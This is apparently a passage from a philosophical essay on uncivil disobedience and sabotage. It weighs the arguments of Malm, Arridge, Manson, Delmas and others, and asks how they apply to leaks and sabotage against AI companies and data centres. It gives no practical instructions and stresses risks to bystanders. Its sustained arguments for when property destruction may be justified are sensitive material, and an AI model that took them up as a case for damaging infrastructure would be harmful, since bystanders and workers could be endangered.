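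Greenwood-Reeves contrasts Delmas with Joseph Raz, who thinks an authority is legitimate when people do better by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. The directives of such an authority replace people's own judgement, even if some of them are mistaken. Raz's view makes sense for food safety, because a regulator can test what shoppers can't. It is much less clear that Congress judges the dangers of AI better than worried researchers do. But if Congress judges badly, that doesn't mean each worried researcher judges well, and the researchers disagree with one another.

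A further objection concerns who may start a struggle on other people's behalf. Notre Dame's reviewer suspects that a theory which starts from the oppressed would give the oppressed a right to resist and much of the say over when to do it, since they usually suffer most if resistance fails. Bobby Sands, an IRA member, illustrates the problem. While the IRA was fighting, most nationalist voters in Northern Ireland supported a non-violent party, so it is doubtful that the IRA was entitled to act for them. AI protesters, by contrast, believe that they are among the potential victims, which gives them standing. But they also say they are acting for everyone, including sick people who would rather have the new medicines sooner, and none of these people asked them to.

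Critics also say that uncivil acts drive away potential supporters. Delmas (2021), in *Uncivil disobedience in an uncivil society*, replies that the research they cite is about violence, and that they have no evidence that covert acts have this effect. "Deep Throat", the secret source who helped the *Washington Post* investigate President Nixon, did not make the public sympathise with Nixon by staying anonymous. She adds that many uncivil acts aren't attempts to persuade anyone, and that the belief in a backlash may help to produce one, since people hesitate to join a movement they expect others to reject. She is right to distinguish secrecy from violence, but this belief is harder to accept as a full explanation of the backlash, because many people simply think it is wrong to smash other people's windows.

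### Who should bear the cost of a protest

Lai and Lim defend some uncivil acts by asking who bears the burden of a protest. In October 2019, activists from the climate group Extinction Rebellion climbed onto a train at a London station during the morning rush hour, and the commuters were furious. They were using public transport, so the commuters had probably contributed less to climate change than most people.

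Lai and Lim start from Rawls's view that, because no constitution is perfect, citizens should put up with some unjust laws if the burdens are limited and don't always fall on the same people. If that is fair, they argue, citizens should also put up with some disruption from people trying to correct those laws. But this reasoning suits injustices for which nobody in particular is responsible. When somebody has designed an unfair arrangement, or sustains it and profits from it, fairness requires them to bear all or most of the burden of correcting it.

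Lai and Lim compare two Australian campaigns against coal. Extinction Rebellion occupied transport hubs in several cities, which held up everyone there, including school pupils and recent migrants. Frontline Action on Coal obstructed the mining company Adani and its contractors, one of which sued for A$375,000. The second campaign was less civil because its main purpose was to stop the work, not to communicate with the public. They think it was nevertheless fairer, and they say the same of two women who damaged an American oil pipeline in 2017.

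Lai and Lim compare such options using morally weighted costs. The more responsible people are for an injustice, the less their losses count. A large loss to a coal company can therefore count for less than a small loss to commuters, and activists may even have to try a targeted uncivil act before a civil one, which reverses the usual rule that they must exhaust civil methods first. Lai and Lim claim only that fairness counts in favour of such acts, not that the acts are right all things considered.

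A company that cannot complain of unfairness may still have other complaints. If a man owes his neighbour money, it is fair that he should pay, but a stranger may not take his car to collect the debt. Lai and Lim explain who ought to bear the cost of solving a problem, but we still need an argument that private citizens may impose it. Companies can also pass their losses on to customers and workers, so a targeted protest may still harm bystanders.

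When the danger is disputed, the weights are uncertain too. Suppose protesters can either block an AI company's door, which costs the company $1 million, or block a road, which costs commuters $300,000. Suppose also that the company's losses count for only a tenth of their value if it is committing a grave injustice, but count in full if it is doing nothing unjust. If the injustice is certain, the weighted cost of blocking the door is $100,000, so blocking the door is fairer. If there is an even chance of each, the expected weighted cost is half of $100,000 plus half of $1 million, or $550,000, so blocking the road is fairer. With these numbers, the protesters would have to be nearly 80% sure of the injustice before they should prefer the door.

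This probability differs from the probability of a disaster. Someone who trusts an estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone can be quite sure that the company is wronging people, even though she expects to survive. She has to ask how far to trust the estimate.

### Leaks from an AI company

Leaking is the easiest to justify, in the case of AI, of the uncivil acts that Delmas defends, even if the engineer who gives a reporter her company's test results stays anonymous. In 1971 a group of peace activists broke into an FBI office, took more than a thousand documents and sent them to reporters. The leak helped end a secret programme against political groups. The activists stayed anonymous for decades, but readers could judge the documents without knowing who had taken them.

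The natural duty of justice supports the engineer if the public needs the results to decide whether to allow the work. It is enough that the danger is credible and that the company has withheld important evidence about it, even if she is wrong that AI will kill people. She also leaves the decision to others, unlike someone who blocks a door because of their own conclusions. If she has misread the results, other researchers can correct her.

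But the requirement to do no more harm than necessary severely restricts what the engineer may leak. Publishing technical details might help competitors build the same system sooner, and releasing the model itself might bring about the disaster she fears. Greenwood-Reeves points out that leaks can harm people in ways nobody foresaw. Delmas replies that nobody can foresee the long-term harm of deferring to unjust policies either. That is true, but it gives the engineer no reason to publish more than the public needs. If a congressional committee would take the evidence seriously and keep the dangerous parts secret, she should go to the committee first.

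### Rescue from a danger that may not exist

Delmas takes seriously what activists say about their duties. One of her examples is a French group, led by Bové, of more than six thousand people who have vowed to destroy genetically modified crops. The group objects partly to corporate control of farming, but many opponents of these crops also consider them dangerous. Most scientists think the approved ones are as safe to eat as other crops. If the scientists are right, anyone who destroys a field to protect people's health harms a farmer without making anyone safer.

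The duty to rescue normally applies when somebody is plainly in danger and a rescuer can help without sacrificing much. *The nature and limits of the duty of rescue* bases this duty on a direct physical encounter, which would exclude nearly everyone whom AI might kill. Delmas rejects this narrow view because she thinks people also have a duty to help distant victims whose plight they know about. But those victims are already in trouble, whereas the victims of an AI takeover are so far hypothetical.

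Uncertainty alone doesn't cancel the duty. Someone who sees a swimmer lying face down in a lake should go and check, even if he is probably just floating, because checking takes her little effort and burdens no one else. Likewise, a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe is enough to require people to sign a letter or answer a legislator's questions honestly, but it is not obviously enough to require an engineer to risk prison. Acts that place heavy burdens on other people are harder still to defend as rescue, since a duty to make modest sacrifices for others doesn't entitle anyone to impose large sacrifices on them. The Samaritan duty therefore supports a mass movement in which many people each make a small sacrifice better than it supports drastic action by a few.

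Protest is also a slow and unreliable way to rescue people, because it depends on an audience that may not listen. Wellman's original argument also counts against the protesters here. A state protects people partly by giving them common rules to follow when they disagree about what is dangerous. If everyone who suspected a deadly threat broke the law to avert it, people would lose some of that protection.

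The fairness ground applies only to schemes that unjustly burden some people for the benefit of others. AI development partly fits, because shareholders, employees and customers get most of the benefits while everyone shares the risk. But an AI that killed everyone would kill the companies' owners too, whereas segregation largely spared white southerners. AI development is also easier to leave than segregation was, since a customer can cancel a subscription and an engineer can resign. Delmas would reply that leaving doesn't reform anything. That reply is strongest when applied to an engineer who was well paid to help build what she now fears. But if the engineer objects to the risk, and not to a harm that is already happening, such as job losses, then whether the scheme is unjust depends on how large the risk is. An objection to job losses supports resistance on behalf of the workers, but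 not a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Of Delmas's grounds, membership depends least on the odds of disaster, because it supports the complaint that a few companies decide how much danger everyone must live with. That complaint is weakest for Americans, who can vote and lobby. People in other countries have much less say, but they don't belong to the political community whose laws they would need to change.

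The factual case for climate activism is much stronger, since decades of measurements support it. Even so, Justice Everywhere's *Resistance against climate injustice beyond civil disobedience?* accepts that climate change involves great injustice but argues that most uncivil acts of resistance to it are not morally justified. Delmas is more permissive, and includes unjust environmental and energy policies among those that citizens should force their governments to reform. Anyone extending her view to AI would have to argue both that uncivil resistance can be right and that the danger is real, whereas climate activists can usually take the danger for granted.

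## Malm on sabotaging fossil fuel infrastructure

Andreas Malm, a Swedish climate scholar and activist, takes the danger of climate change for granted and asks why activists respond to it so mildly. In 1995 he was one of about 500 protesters who tried to keep the delegates to the first UN climate summit, in Berlin, from leaving the building, but the delegates left by a back door. In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*, Malm (2021) notes that annual carbon dioxide emissions have since grown by some 60%, even though the protests have grown too, with about 1.5 million people joining the school strike of 15 March 2019. He concludes that the movement should add sabotage to its peaceful methods. Despite its title, the book gives hardly any practical advice about sabotage.

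### Why Malm thinks peaceful protest is not enough

Malm thinks activists don't have time to keep protesting peacefully and hope to win later, because fossil fuel equipment lasts so long. The owner of a power plant expects to run it for about 40 years and loses money if anyone shuts it early. Malm cites a 2019 study by Dan Tong and colleagues, which found that the plants already running would take the world past 1.5°C of warming if they ran for their normal lifetimes. With the plants then planned, emissions would also nearly reach the limit for 2°C. Keeping to 1.5°C would therefore require banning new equipment and closing much of the existing equipment early.

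Malm thinks governments won't order this unless they are forced to, since it would mean destroying an enormous amount of private wealth. He wants activists to impose the ban themselves by damaging new equipment until investors regard it as a bad risk. They need to damage only enough to make the threat credible. Their attacks would also show that existing equipment can be shut down. He expects states to close the industry eventually, under pressure from a movement that includes saboteurs, and doesn't think saboteurs could do it alone.

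The first step of this argument is weaker than it looks. Daniel Sherrell, an American climate organiser, debated Malm in *Should Environmental Activists Sabotage Fossil Fuel Infrastructure?* (2022). He pointed out that in 2009 the world was heading for as much as 6°C of warming by 2100, and that activism, government action and better technology had since brought this down to just under 3°C. Malm compares the results of protest with what the climate needs, and by that standard protest has failed. Sherrell's comparison with what might have happened otherwise is a fairer test of a method, though nobody knows how much of the improvement the protesters caused.

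Some of Malm's figures are old. In 2018, about two-thirds of the money invested in generating energy went to oil, gas and coal. By 2025, the International Energy Agency put investment in clean energy, which it defines broadly, at about twice investment in fossil fuels. Emissions were still rising, so Malm can argue that the change is too slow, but he would find it harder to argue that investors won't move away from fossil fuels without sabotage.

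Even if peaceful protest has failed, sabotage might not do better. The political theorist Battistoni (2022), in *Is Sabotage a Pipe Dream?*, calls it "oddly comforting" to think that blowing up a pipeline would succeed where movements have failed.

### The suffragettes and the civil rights movement

Malm's evidence that sabotage works comes mostly from history. Climate groups such as Extinction Rebellion compare themselves to the suffragettes and the civil rights movement, but Malm thinks they leave out the violent parts of that history.

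The Women's Social and Political Union, the main militant suffragette group, turned to smashing windows after years of fruitless petitions. When its hopes of a law giving women the vote collapsed in early 1913, it began a campaign of arson, and it claimed responsibility for 337 attacks in about a year and a half. Malm stresses that the suffragettes took great care not to hurt anyone and that nobody died, but fires they set in the post burned several postal workers. He doesn't want activists to copy the suffragettes' choice of targets. Burning a tea pavilion had little to do with the vote, whereas he thinks fossil fuel machines are themselves the problem.

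Malm argues that the non-violent civil rights campaign depended partly on armed protection, because black southerners with guns guarded many of the movement's meetings and houses against the Ku Klux Klan. He also credits the threat of unrest. When white supremacists set off bombs in Birmingham in 1963, black residents rioted. Malm argues that President Kennedy's advisers then feared worse, and that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because King had come to look like the lesser evil. Sociologists call it a radical flank effect when a movement's radicals change the level of support for its moderates.

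*On Andreas Malm's How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (Martin, Christoyannopoulos and colleagues, 2024) collects replies from several scholars of non-violence. Brian Martin objects that Malm assumes violence was essential whenever a successful campaign used both violent and non-violent methods. One could just as well assume that the non-violent methods were essential, because nearly every violent campaign has used them too. British women first got the vote in 1918, more than three years after the Union had suspended its attacks because of the war. Historians can argue that the attacks helped, did nothing or caused delay.

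Malm's history still supports a more modest claim, that movements have won without being entirely peaceful. This is a good answer to people who say that any violence dooms a cause, but it gives activists no positive reason to take up sabotage.

### Luxury and subsistence

Malm thinks some emissions are more legitimate targets than others. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Henry Shue, who argued in 1993 that emissions from luxuries differ morally from those that people need to survive. A farmer whose rice paddy gives off methane has no other way to eat, while a yacht owner doesn't need to sail. Shue compared the world to a family in an emergency, which pawns its jewellery before it sells its blankets.

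Shue wanted to leave poor people room to emit, but Malm thinks there is hardly any left for anyone. He thinks this makes luxury emissions worse, because they now do immediate harm and the rich people responsible can move somewhere safer when storms come. He cites a study that found that the world's 300 superyachts emit as much carbon dioxide in a year as Burundi's 10 million inhabitants. He thinks luxuries are demoralising, even though they are not most of the problem, because people who see that nobody will give up even a yacht lose hope that anything else will change.

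In 2007 Malm helped start a campaign in Sweden whose members deflated the tyres of SUVs in rich neighbourhoods and left leaflets explaining why. By their count, they had targeted more than 1,500 cars by December. Some owners sent death threats. Sales of Volvo SUVs fell by 27% in the second half of that year, and the activists took some of the credit, but a fall in national sales can have many causes. Martin remarks that nobody seems to have checked whether the owners switched to smaller cars.

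The distinction between luxury and subsistence makes Malm's position much more humane than a general attack on fossil fuels would be. But it is hard to reconcile with his plan to frighten investors, because sabotaging a new gas pipeline may cut off hospital wards as well as heated swimming pools.

### Is damaging property violence?

In 2016 and 2017 Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, two American Catholic activists, damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline and the machines used to build it, and then confessed in public. They called their actions non-violent because they had never threatened anyone's life. A federal judge sentenced Reznicek to eight years in prison, applying a terrorism provision, and Montoya to six. Malm admires the two women but thinks their actions were violent, though not terrorism. He defines terrorism as the deliberately indiscriminate killing of innocent civilians in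 order to spread terror, and they had killed nobody.

He does call what they did violence. By his definition, people act violently if they intentionally use physical force to damage a thing against its owner's wishes. He argues that hardly anybody would call a crowd non-violent if it wrecked every shop on the Champs-Élysées. But he insists that violence against things is different in kind from violence against people, because a car feels no pain and has no rights.

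Anyone who accepts this definition of violence has to treat sabotage as a pro tanto wrong that needs a strong justification, as Malm does. They also can't claim the good reputation that non-violent movements enjoy, or rely on defences of lawbreaking that cover only non-violent acts, such as Rawls's. And they can't assume that everything they call violent is serious, since the definition covers snapping a stranger's pencil.

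The Australian novelist Mills, in *The Trouble with (non)Violence*, thinks Malm concedes too much by counting property destruction as violence. She would define violence as harm to others, and would include damage to objects only if they sustain life, such as a water supply or a farm. Following the philosopher Judith Butler, she argues that governments call protesters violent to justify cracking down on them. In her view, a definition that includes broken windows makes this easier and treats property as if it mattered as much as people.

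Mills is right that officials abuse the word, but her definition has awkward results. In a comment on *What to do about climate change (3)*, a blog post by the philosopher Robeyns (2022), one reader imagined thugs who smash everything in your house without touching you, and said that you would hardly call them non-violent. Mills could reply that the violence lies in the threat to you. That is a good reply, but it means she can't classify an act of sabotage until she knows how it affected the people nearby. A night watchman, for example, might find masked strangers wrecking machinery just as frightening. Calling an act non-violent also doesn't show that it is permissible, since embezzlement is non-violent but still wrong.

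Some researchers use a third category. Alexei Anisin, a contributor to Martin and colleagues' forum, separates "unarmed violence" from both armed struggle and peaceful protest because he thinks earlier studies counted many riotous campaigns as non-violent. The category is useful for that purpose, but it is too broad for ethics because it groups sabotage with throwing rocks at the police. A category limited to damaging things would avoid this, but its defenders would still need to say which rules apply to it and how to treat a fire in a building that may be occupied.

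Malm's usage is closest to how most people talk, and it has the merit of making saboteurs justify themselves. But none of these labels shows whether a particular act is wrong. Chris Armstrong, a political theorist at Southampton, suggested in the discussion under Robeyns's post that it would be better to separate harmful acts from harmless ones. A peaceful roadblock that keeps an ambulance from reaching a hospital can do more harm than a broken window in an empty office.

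Armstrong's question is better, as long as it covers risks as well as results. The economist John Quiggin pointed out in the same discussion that bombs often go off early and kill people nearby, including the bomb-makers. So a saboteur who has hurt nobody may only have been lucky.

### The rule against harming people

Malm wants climate saboteurs to follow the original rules of uMkhonto we Sizwe (MK), the armed wing of the African National Congress, which fought apartheid in South Africa. Those rules forbade members to endanger life. Nelson Mandela, MK's first commander, chose sabotage over guerrilla war because it did the least harm to people. Malm also thinks that destroying what people need to survive, such as a family's last olive trees, comes close to attacking the people themselves.

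It is less clear how firmly Malm holds to his rule against violence against people. Armstrong, in *Andreas Malm, How to Blow Up a Pipeline*, reads the rule as strategic, since Malm says that terrorism would be catastrophic "for the movement" in the political climate of the time. On this reading, Malm leaves open violence against people if attacks on property don't soon bring emissions down. Malm also objects on moral grounds, saying that killing is presumptively wrong whatever its effects on the movement. But a presumption can be overridden, and this one would be very hard to maintain in a cause that he thinks concerns everyone's survival.

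MK's history suggests that a sabotage campaign can escalate to killing people. Mandela said that if sabotage failed, the group was prepared to go on to guerrilla warfare and terrorism. In 1983 it bombed a street outside the South African air force's headquarters in Pretoria, killing 19 people, including the two bombers. In his exchange with Sherrell, Malm imagined an angry crowd taking over a fossil fuel company's headquarters and burning it to the ground, and asked who could object. People who accept his rule could object, because an angry crowd can't make sure that nobody is left inside, and firefighters will have to go in.

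### How would sabotage make governments act?

Malm says that only states can complete the transition away from fossil fuels, but the sabotage he advocates targets pipelines and SUVs. Armstrong finds the connection puzzling, because flat tyres in Stockholm don't obviously give a government any reason to close a coal mine. Robeyns adds that the fossil fuel industry has great influence over the state in many countries, and wonders whether those countries need to become more democratic first.

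Scheuerman (2023), in *How Not to Defend Blowing Up a Pipeline*, finds serious tensions in Malm's position, and thinks Malm describes non-violent protest unfairly and leaves some of his central ideas unexplained. One tension is that Malm thinks the ruling classes are so committed to profit that neither arguments nor disasters can move them, yet he expects them to give in when a few machines are damaged. This isn't a contradiction, because people who ignore arguments may still respond to costs. But a government that protects the oil industry may find it cheaper to hire guards and pass harsher laws than to close power plants.

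Sherrell predicts that the United States would do this. He accepts the moral case completely, and says destroying infrastructure would be a duty if it were likely to lower temperatures by even a few tenths of a degree. But he thinks it would have backfired in 2022. Both parties would have condemned it, voters would have blamed it for higher energy prices, and Democrats would have dropped their climate bills. Dozens of capable young organisers would have gone to prison for decades. He also doubts that the authorities would let a sabotage campaign grow large enough to affect emissions or investors.

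Malm replies that climate deniers were never going to be persuaded, and that sabotage is meant to impose costs on companies. He expects the rest of the public to become more tolerant of it as the weather gets worse. His reply deals with the deniers better than with the people Sherrell worries about, who accept climate science but would turn against a movement that made their heating more expensive.

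Another contributor to the forum, the political scientist Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham, explains why even sympathetic people may object to sabotage. Some blame companies for climate change, while others blame governments or Western economic development in general, so they will disagree about whose property is a fair target. Martin adds that peaceful protesters gain sympathy when the police beat them, because onlookers can see that it is unfair. Saboteurs rarely gain sympathy in this way because they look like the aggressors.

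### Fossil fuels and AI compared

Malm's argument rests partly on a deadline, and that part may fit AI even better than fossil fuels, because some people who fear AI think there are only a few years left. The other parts fit AI much less well. One reader of Robeyns's post objected to arguments from deadlines by listing other causes that have them, including nuclear war, habitat loss and unfriendly AI. He concluded that deadlines are an ordinary part of politics and no reason to step outside it. That goes too far, since a deadline does matter if it is real and the danger is grave.

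Fossil fuels are already killing people. Sherrell cites an estimate that air pollution from them killed 8 million in 2018, not counting deaths from floods and heatwaves. Malm says the worst is still to come, so he relies on forecasts too, but they extend a trend that scientists have measured for decades. AI also does harm now, such as when someone loses a job to it, but nobody has yet died in an AI takeover, and the present harms would not justify the measures that a coming extinction might.

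This difference also weakens Malm's reply to Sherrell. Malm expects the public to accept sabotage more readily as the planet warms, because each disaster will be harder to deny than the last. With AI, there may be no such series of warnings. People could lose control of it within a few years if Paul Christiano is right, perhaps before most of them believe this could happen. But if Yann LeCun is right, the disaster will never come, and the public will have no reason to forgive the damage caused by sabotage.

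Scientists also agree far more about the climate. Hardly any climate scientist doubts that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, whereas winners of the Turing Award disagree about whether AI threatens humanity at all. The typical answer of 5% in the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers is alarming, but it means that most of them expected things to turn out well enough for humanity to survive. (Agreement about the climate doesn't extend to politics, and there is no scientific consensus that breaking a pipeline would help.)

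For sabotage, the most important difference between fossil fuels and AI is how far harm can be traced to each installation. Engineers can estimate how much carbon dioxide a coal plant will emit over its lifetime, and each tonne adds a little to the warming. A saboteur who closed one plant for good, without others burning more to replace it, would therefore have done some good even if the rest of the campaign failed. Nobody can make a similar estimate of how much a data centre will contribute to an AI catastrophe. If one happens, it will probably come from one system or a few, which nobody can identify in advance, and most data centres will have no part in it. A company that loses a data centre can move its work elsewhere or fall behind a competitor that may be less careful, so closing some of them might achieve nothing. It would help only if it bought time and somebody used that time well.

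People who fear AI can point out that responsibility for it is more concentrated than responsibility for burning fossil fuels. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. This makes it easier for a campaign to name those responsible, which helps a boycott or a lawsuit at least as much as it helps sabotage.

Both kinds of equipment have innocent uses. A power plant heats homes, and a data centre may hold hospital records or run weather forecasts alongside AI. An outsider can't easily tell what a given building is used for, so a saboteur trying to follow Malm's rule against harming people would often not know whether she was breaking it. His distinction between luxury and subsistence doesn't help her much either. Writing limericks with a chatbot is a luxury, but Christiano isn't afraid of that use. The self-improving systems that worry him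 most may also find new medicines, which aren't a luxury.

Lock-in is also weaker, because AI chips go out of date within several years rather than 40. A government that decided to stop in 2030 would not be stuck with machines that investors needed to run until 2070. The release of a dangerous system might be impossible to undo, however, and damaging a building after the system had spread would not contain it.

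Malm also draws on William Smith, who thinks people taking direct action should ideally be able to cite an agreement that their opponents have broken. Climate activists have the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which governments promised to limit warming. No treaty commits governments to stop or slow the development of advanced AI. Smith doesn't treat this condition as essential if the harm is severe and urgent enough, but people disagree about whether that is true of AI.

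An activist could apply Malm's argument to data centres without any of these difficulties by objecting to the gas that many of them burn for electricity. That would be a climate objection, however, and it would apply equally to an aluminium smelter.

Few recent attacks on AI-driven machines have had much to do with the kind of sabotage Malm defends. In June 2025, people in Los Angeles set fire to several Waymo driverless taxis during protests against immigration raids. Stop AI was protesting against AI itself when it blockaded OpenAI that year, but none of Wynd Kaufmyn's convictions was for property damage.

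## Sabotage as defence of others

If a man is about to shoot someone and a passer-by can stop him only by breaking his rifle, hardly anyone would object if she broke it. She destroys his property, but she doesn't owe him a new rifle. The strongest philosophical argument for sabotage is that if people may destroy an attacker's weapon to save a victim, they may sometimes destroy other property that threatens people's lives. Malm defends sabotage mainly as a way to frighten investors and put pressure on governments. Someone who breaks a weapon isn't trying to influence anybody, so she needs public sympathy less, but she does need the victim to end up safer.

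Two recent papers apply this reasoning to ecotage (sabotage for environmental ends). In *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, Arridge (2023) argues that some companies have lost the right to complain when people destroy their property. In *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism*, Manson (2024) borrows five conditions from the ethics of war to decide when ecotage is permissible in a democracy.

### Liability and the lesser evil

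The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two main ways to justify harming people without their consent. One is that they are liable to defensive harm, which means that through their own conduct they have lost the right not to be harmed to avert a threat. A man who is trying to murder somebody is liable in this sense. If his victim injures him, he has no complaint or claim to compensation, and he may not fight back.

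A lesser-evil justification permits harming people who have not lost their right against being harmed, but only to prevent far greater harm. In a well-known thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Many philosophers think she may divert it to save the five, even though this infringes the workman's right to life, which he has done nothing to lose. Many people also think that someone owes compensation for harm justified in this way.

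Both justifications apply to property. The gunman is liable to the loss of his rifle. If the passer-by instead has to smash a shopkeeper's window to reach a fire extinguisher, the shopkeeper isn't liable to anything, and she ought to pay for the glass. (A saboteur who stays anonymous can't easily pay anyone.)

A single act of sabotage can harm both people who are liable to be harmed and people who are not. Damage to a pipeline costs the oil company money, but it may also leave a household without heating. The philosopher Jeff McMahan therefore applies two tests of proportionality. Harm to liable people must be narrowly proportionate, which is a fairly permissive test, since a victim may injure an attacker more severely than the attacker would have injured him. Harm to everyone else must be widely proportionate, which requires the good achieved to be much greater than the harm.

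### Arridge's argument

Arridge presents his argument formally. In outline, it has five premises:

1. Runaway climate change will severely harm many present and future people.
2. Some agents, whom he calls climate aggressors, culpably and wrongly contribute an enormous amount to it.
3. Anyone who culpably and wrongly harms others becomes liable to defensive harm that is effective and proportionate.
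4. The victims, and people acting for them, have a pro tanto permission to inflict such harm.
5. Destroying a climate aggressor's property can be an effective and proportionate way to stop or slow the harm.

He concludes that ecotage is pro tanto justified insofar as it is an effective and proportionate defence of oneself or others.

Arridge's "climate aggressors" are mainly large companies. He argues that oil companies have known for decades how much harm they do and could have changed course, but instead lobbied against laws that would have helped replace their products. He rejects the excuse that competition leaves them little choice, because the largest companies helped create the economic system they would be blaming.

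Most philosophers add that defensive harm must be necessary, meaning that nothing less harmful would stop the attack. Arridge thinks a strict version of this rule is unfair to victims. Suppose you can stop an attacker by hitting him hard or, because he is very ticklish, by tickling his cheek with a feather. Nobody can expect you to know he is ticklish, and the feather might fail, so Arridge thinks you may hit him. Similarly, he thinks people may choose sabotage over a long peaceful campaign if sabotage is more likely to work. His view is closer to the usual rule than it seems, because the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that necessity already depends on each option's chance of success, and plausibly on the defender's evidence too. On either version, a saboteur has to compare the prospects of sabotage with those of lawful protest. Arridge says that a proper comparison would need political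 science, history and economics.

His conclusion is also only pro tanto. Suppose Bob is about to break your arm, and you can stop him by breaking his little finger. Bob is liable to that harm, but breaking his finger would still be wrong if it also did enormous harm to a bystander. Arridge accepts that blowing up a pipeline could injure bystanders, turn the public against the climate movement, or raise oil prices for the world's poorest people. He suggests that the saboteur may not be responsible for higher prices, because governments and markets intervene between the damage and the price. This reply is hard to reconcile with his fifth premise, because he thinks ecotage can work partly by making investors afraid to build more pipelines, and that effect also depends on other people's decisions.

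Older versions of the argument had a bigger problem, because they justified too much. The novelist Edward Abbey compared the destruction of the American wilderness to a stranger breaking down your door with an axe. In *Monkeywrenching, Perverse Incentives and Ecodefence*, the philosopher Derek Turner (2006) replies that if a forest counts as the home of everyone who lives near it, people may defend it against almost anybody. He imagines a man who cuts down one tree a year on his own land and plants another in its place. On Abbey's reasoning, a neighbour could wreck the man's chainsaw in self-defence. Arridge avoids this problem by requiring wrongful harm to people. An opponent of AI needs a similar limit, because otherwise anything that slightly raises the risk, including a student's laptop, would count as a weapon.

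### Manson's five conditions

Manson considers ecotage pro tanto wrong for two reasons: it breaks the law, and it usually destroys property. To meet the objection that lawbreaking is undemocratic, he argues that saboteurs may appeal only to values that it would be wrong for anyone to reject, most clearly the right to life. A majority that votes to violate basic rights has no legitimate complaint when somebody defends those rights. But someone who destroys a farm because she thinks animals have the same right to life as humans is imposing a view that other people can reject without doing wrong.

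Manson then sets five conditions:

- **Just cause:** the act must protect something like human rights from a serious threat.
- **Reasonable chance of success:** the act must be likely enough to protect it, either by itself or as part of a larger strategy.
- **Proportionality:** the harm must not be excessive, counting side effects such as a crackdown on civil liberties.
- **Necessity:** less harmful methods must have failed, or there must be no time for them.
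- **Discrimination:** the act may target property but not people.

In war, the principle of discrimination separates soldiers from civilians. Manson argues that activists aren't literally at war, so for them it should separate people from things. In his view, threats to the environment almost always involve machines, so stopping the machine is enough, and killing would be disproportionate anyway. He adds that if no argument can justify ecotage without also justifying murder, all ecotage should be impermissible.

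Manson's cases show how demanding these conditions are. Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, two Catholic activists, caused about $6 million of damage when they sabotaged the Dakota Access pipeline, and they delayed the oil by roughly two months. Stop Fossil Fuels, an activist group, credits them with stopping 30 million barrels. Reznicek and Montoya said they had first tried hearings, petitions, boycotts and hunger strikes. They hurt nobody, although their fires may have endangered emergency workers. Manson thinks one can argue, though not straightforwardly, that they met all the conditions. He says they were justified if the delay saved lives.

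That assumption is doubtful. The 30 million barrels are the oil that the pipeline did not carry during the delay. It may still have been burned, because producers could send some of it by rail and sell the rest later.

Manson prefers the Valve Turners, five activists who in 2016 shut down four pipelines that carry oil from Canada into the United States. They warned the operators first and destroyed almost nothing. They also planned to argue in court that they had acted out of necessity, so their act was part of a wider strategy. They got permission to use that defence only in Minnesota, where the judge acquitted the defendants before they could present it. Manson thinks acts like theirs are always preferable to more destructive ones. But oil companies can restart a pipeline far more quickly than they can repair one, so the milder act also prevents less harm.

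Sea Shepherd, a conservation group that has sabotaged many whaling expeditions, claims to have sunk at least ten whaling ships. Manson reports some minor injuries but no deaths. Japan kept whaling after an international moratorium in 1986, and diplomacy had little effect, so he thinks the group plausibly meets the necessity condition. The group also seems likely to meet the proportionality condition, though he admits that some of its attacks may have been too risky. Its chance of success was unusually good. Japan's whalers say they caught hundreds fewer whales a year and eventually left Antarctic waters. Stopping a ship from hunting saved whales that season, and few other fleets were waiting to take its place.

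### The harm an act averts

To justify sabotage as defence of others, people need to know how much harm it would avert, which can be far less than the harm the target threatens.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 2% chance of a disaster that would kill 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 2% of 10,000, or 200. If a saboteur closed the plant for good and nobody else took over its work, she would reduce that number to zero.

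Now suppose there is a 90% chance that production moves to another plant with the same risk, which would only shift the danger to different people. The closure then removes the danger in only 10% of cases, so it averts 20 expected deaths. Suppose also that damaging the plant has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills 3,000 people, which adds 30 expected deaths. Overall, the sabotage would then increase expected deaths by 10.

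With these numbers she would break even if the chance of replacement were 85%, because closing the plant would then avert 15% of the 200 deaths, or 30. But breaking even isn't enough, because the 3,000 people at risk from the damage aren't liable to be harmed, so she needs a lesser-evil justification. If that required saving five people for each one killed, as in the trolley case, she would have to avert 150 deaths, and the chance of replacement could be no higher than 25%. Nobody has established that five to one is the right ratio, but any ratio well above one to one would make the sabotage much harder to justify.

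All of this holds whether or not the plant's owner is a decent person. If he has hidden safety reports, he may have lost his right to object if his machines are destroyed, but the neighbours can still object to the extra danger.

A defender of sabotage could rightly say that the second company is to blame if it chooses to run a dangerous plant, but that doesn't help the people the saboteur meant to protect. If a gunman's accomplice immediately hands him another rifle, the passer-by who broke the first one hasn't saved anybody. She has done the gunman no wrong, and that may be a sufficient defence if she put nobody else at risk. But if she endangered bystanders, she needs a benefit to weigh against that danger.

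Some philosophers defend hopeless resistance. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man surrounded by killers who can shoot one or two of them but can't save himself. Many people think he may shoot, and philosophers have suggested that he is defending his honour or protesting against the wrong. A saboteur could give a similar defence for damaging a pipeline that will soon be running again. But these suggestions justify harming the attackers, and it is much harder to see how the saboteur's honour could justify a risk to people who live nearby.

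### Whose property may people damage?

Machines can't be guilty of anything, so, as Farsight's *The Ethics of Ecological Sabotage* notes, the question of liability concerns their owners. In a later conference paper, *Ecotage*, Arridge complains that philosophers have made little attempt to work out which owners are liable, and proposes a scheme that combines carbon accounting with theories of responsibility.

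Whether an AI company is liable to defensive harm depends partly on what makes anyone liable. On one view, only people who are to blame for a threat are liable. A company with good reason to think its system is safe would then not be liable, even if it turned out to be wrong. McMahan holds instead that moral responsibility for a threat is enough. In his example, a careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car through no fault of her own and is about to hit a pedestrian. She is liable because she knew that driving is risky and chose to drive. On his view, a company could be liable for a dangerous system that it had honestly thought safe. But if the system threatens nobody, as Yann LeCun would expect, neither view makes the company liable for posing a threat.

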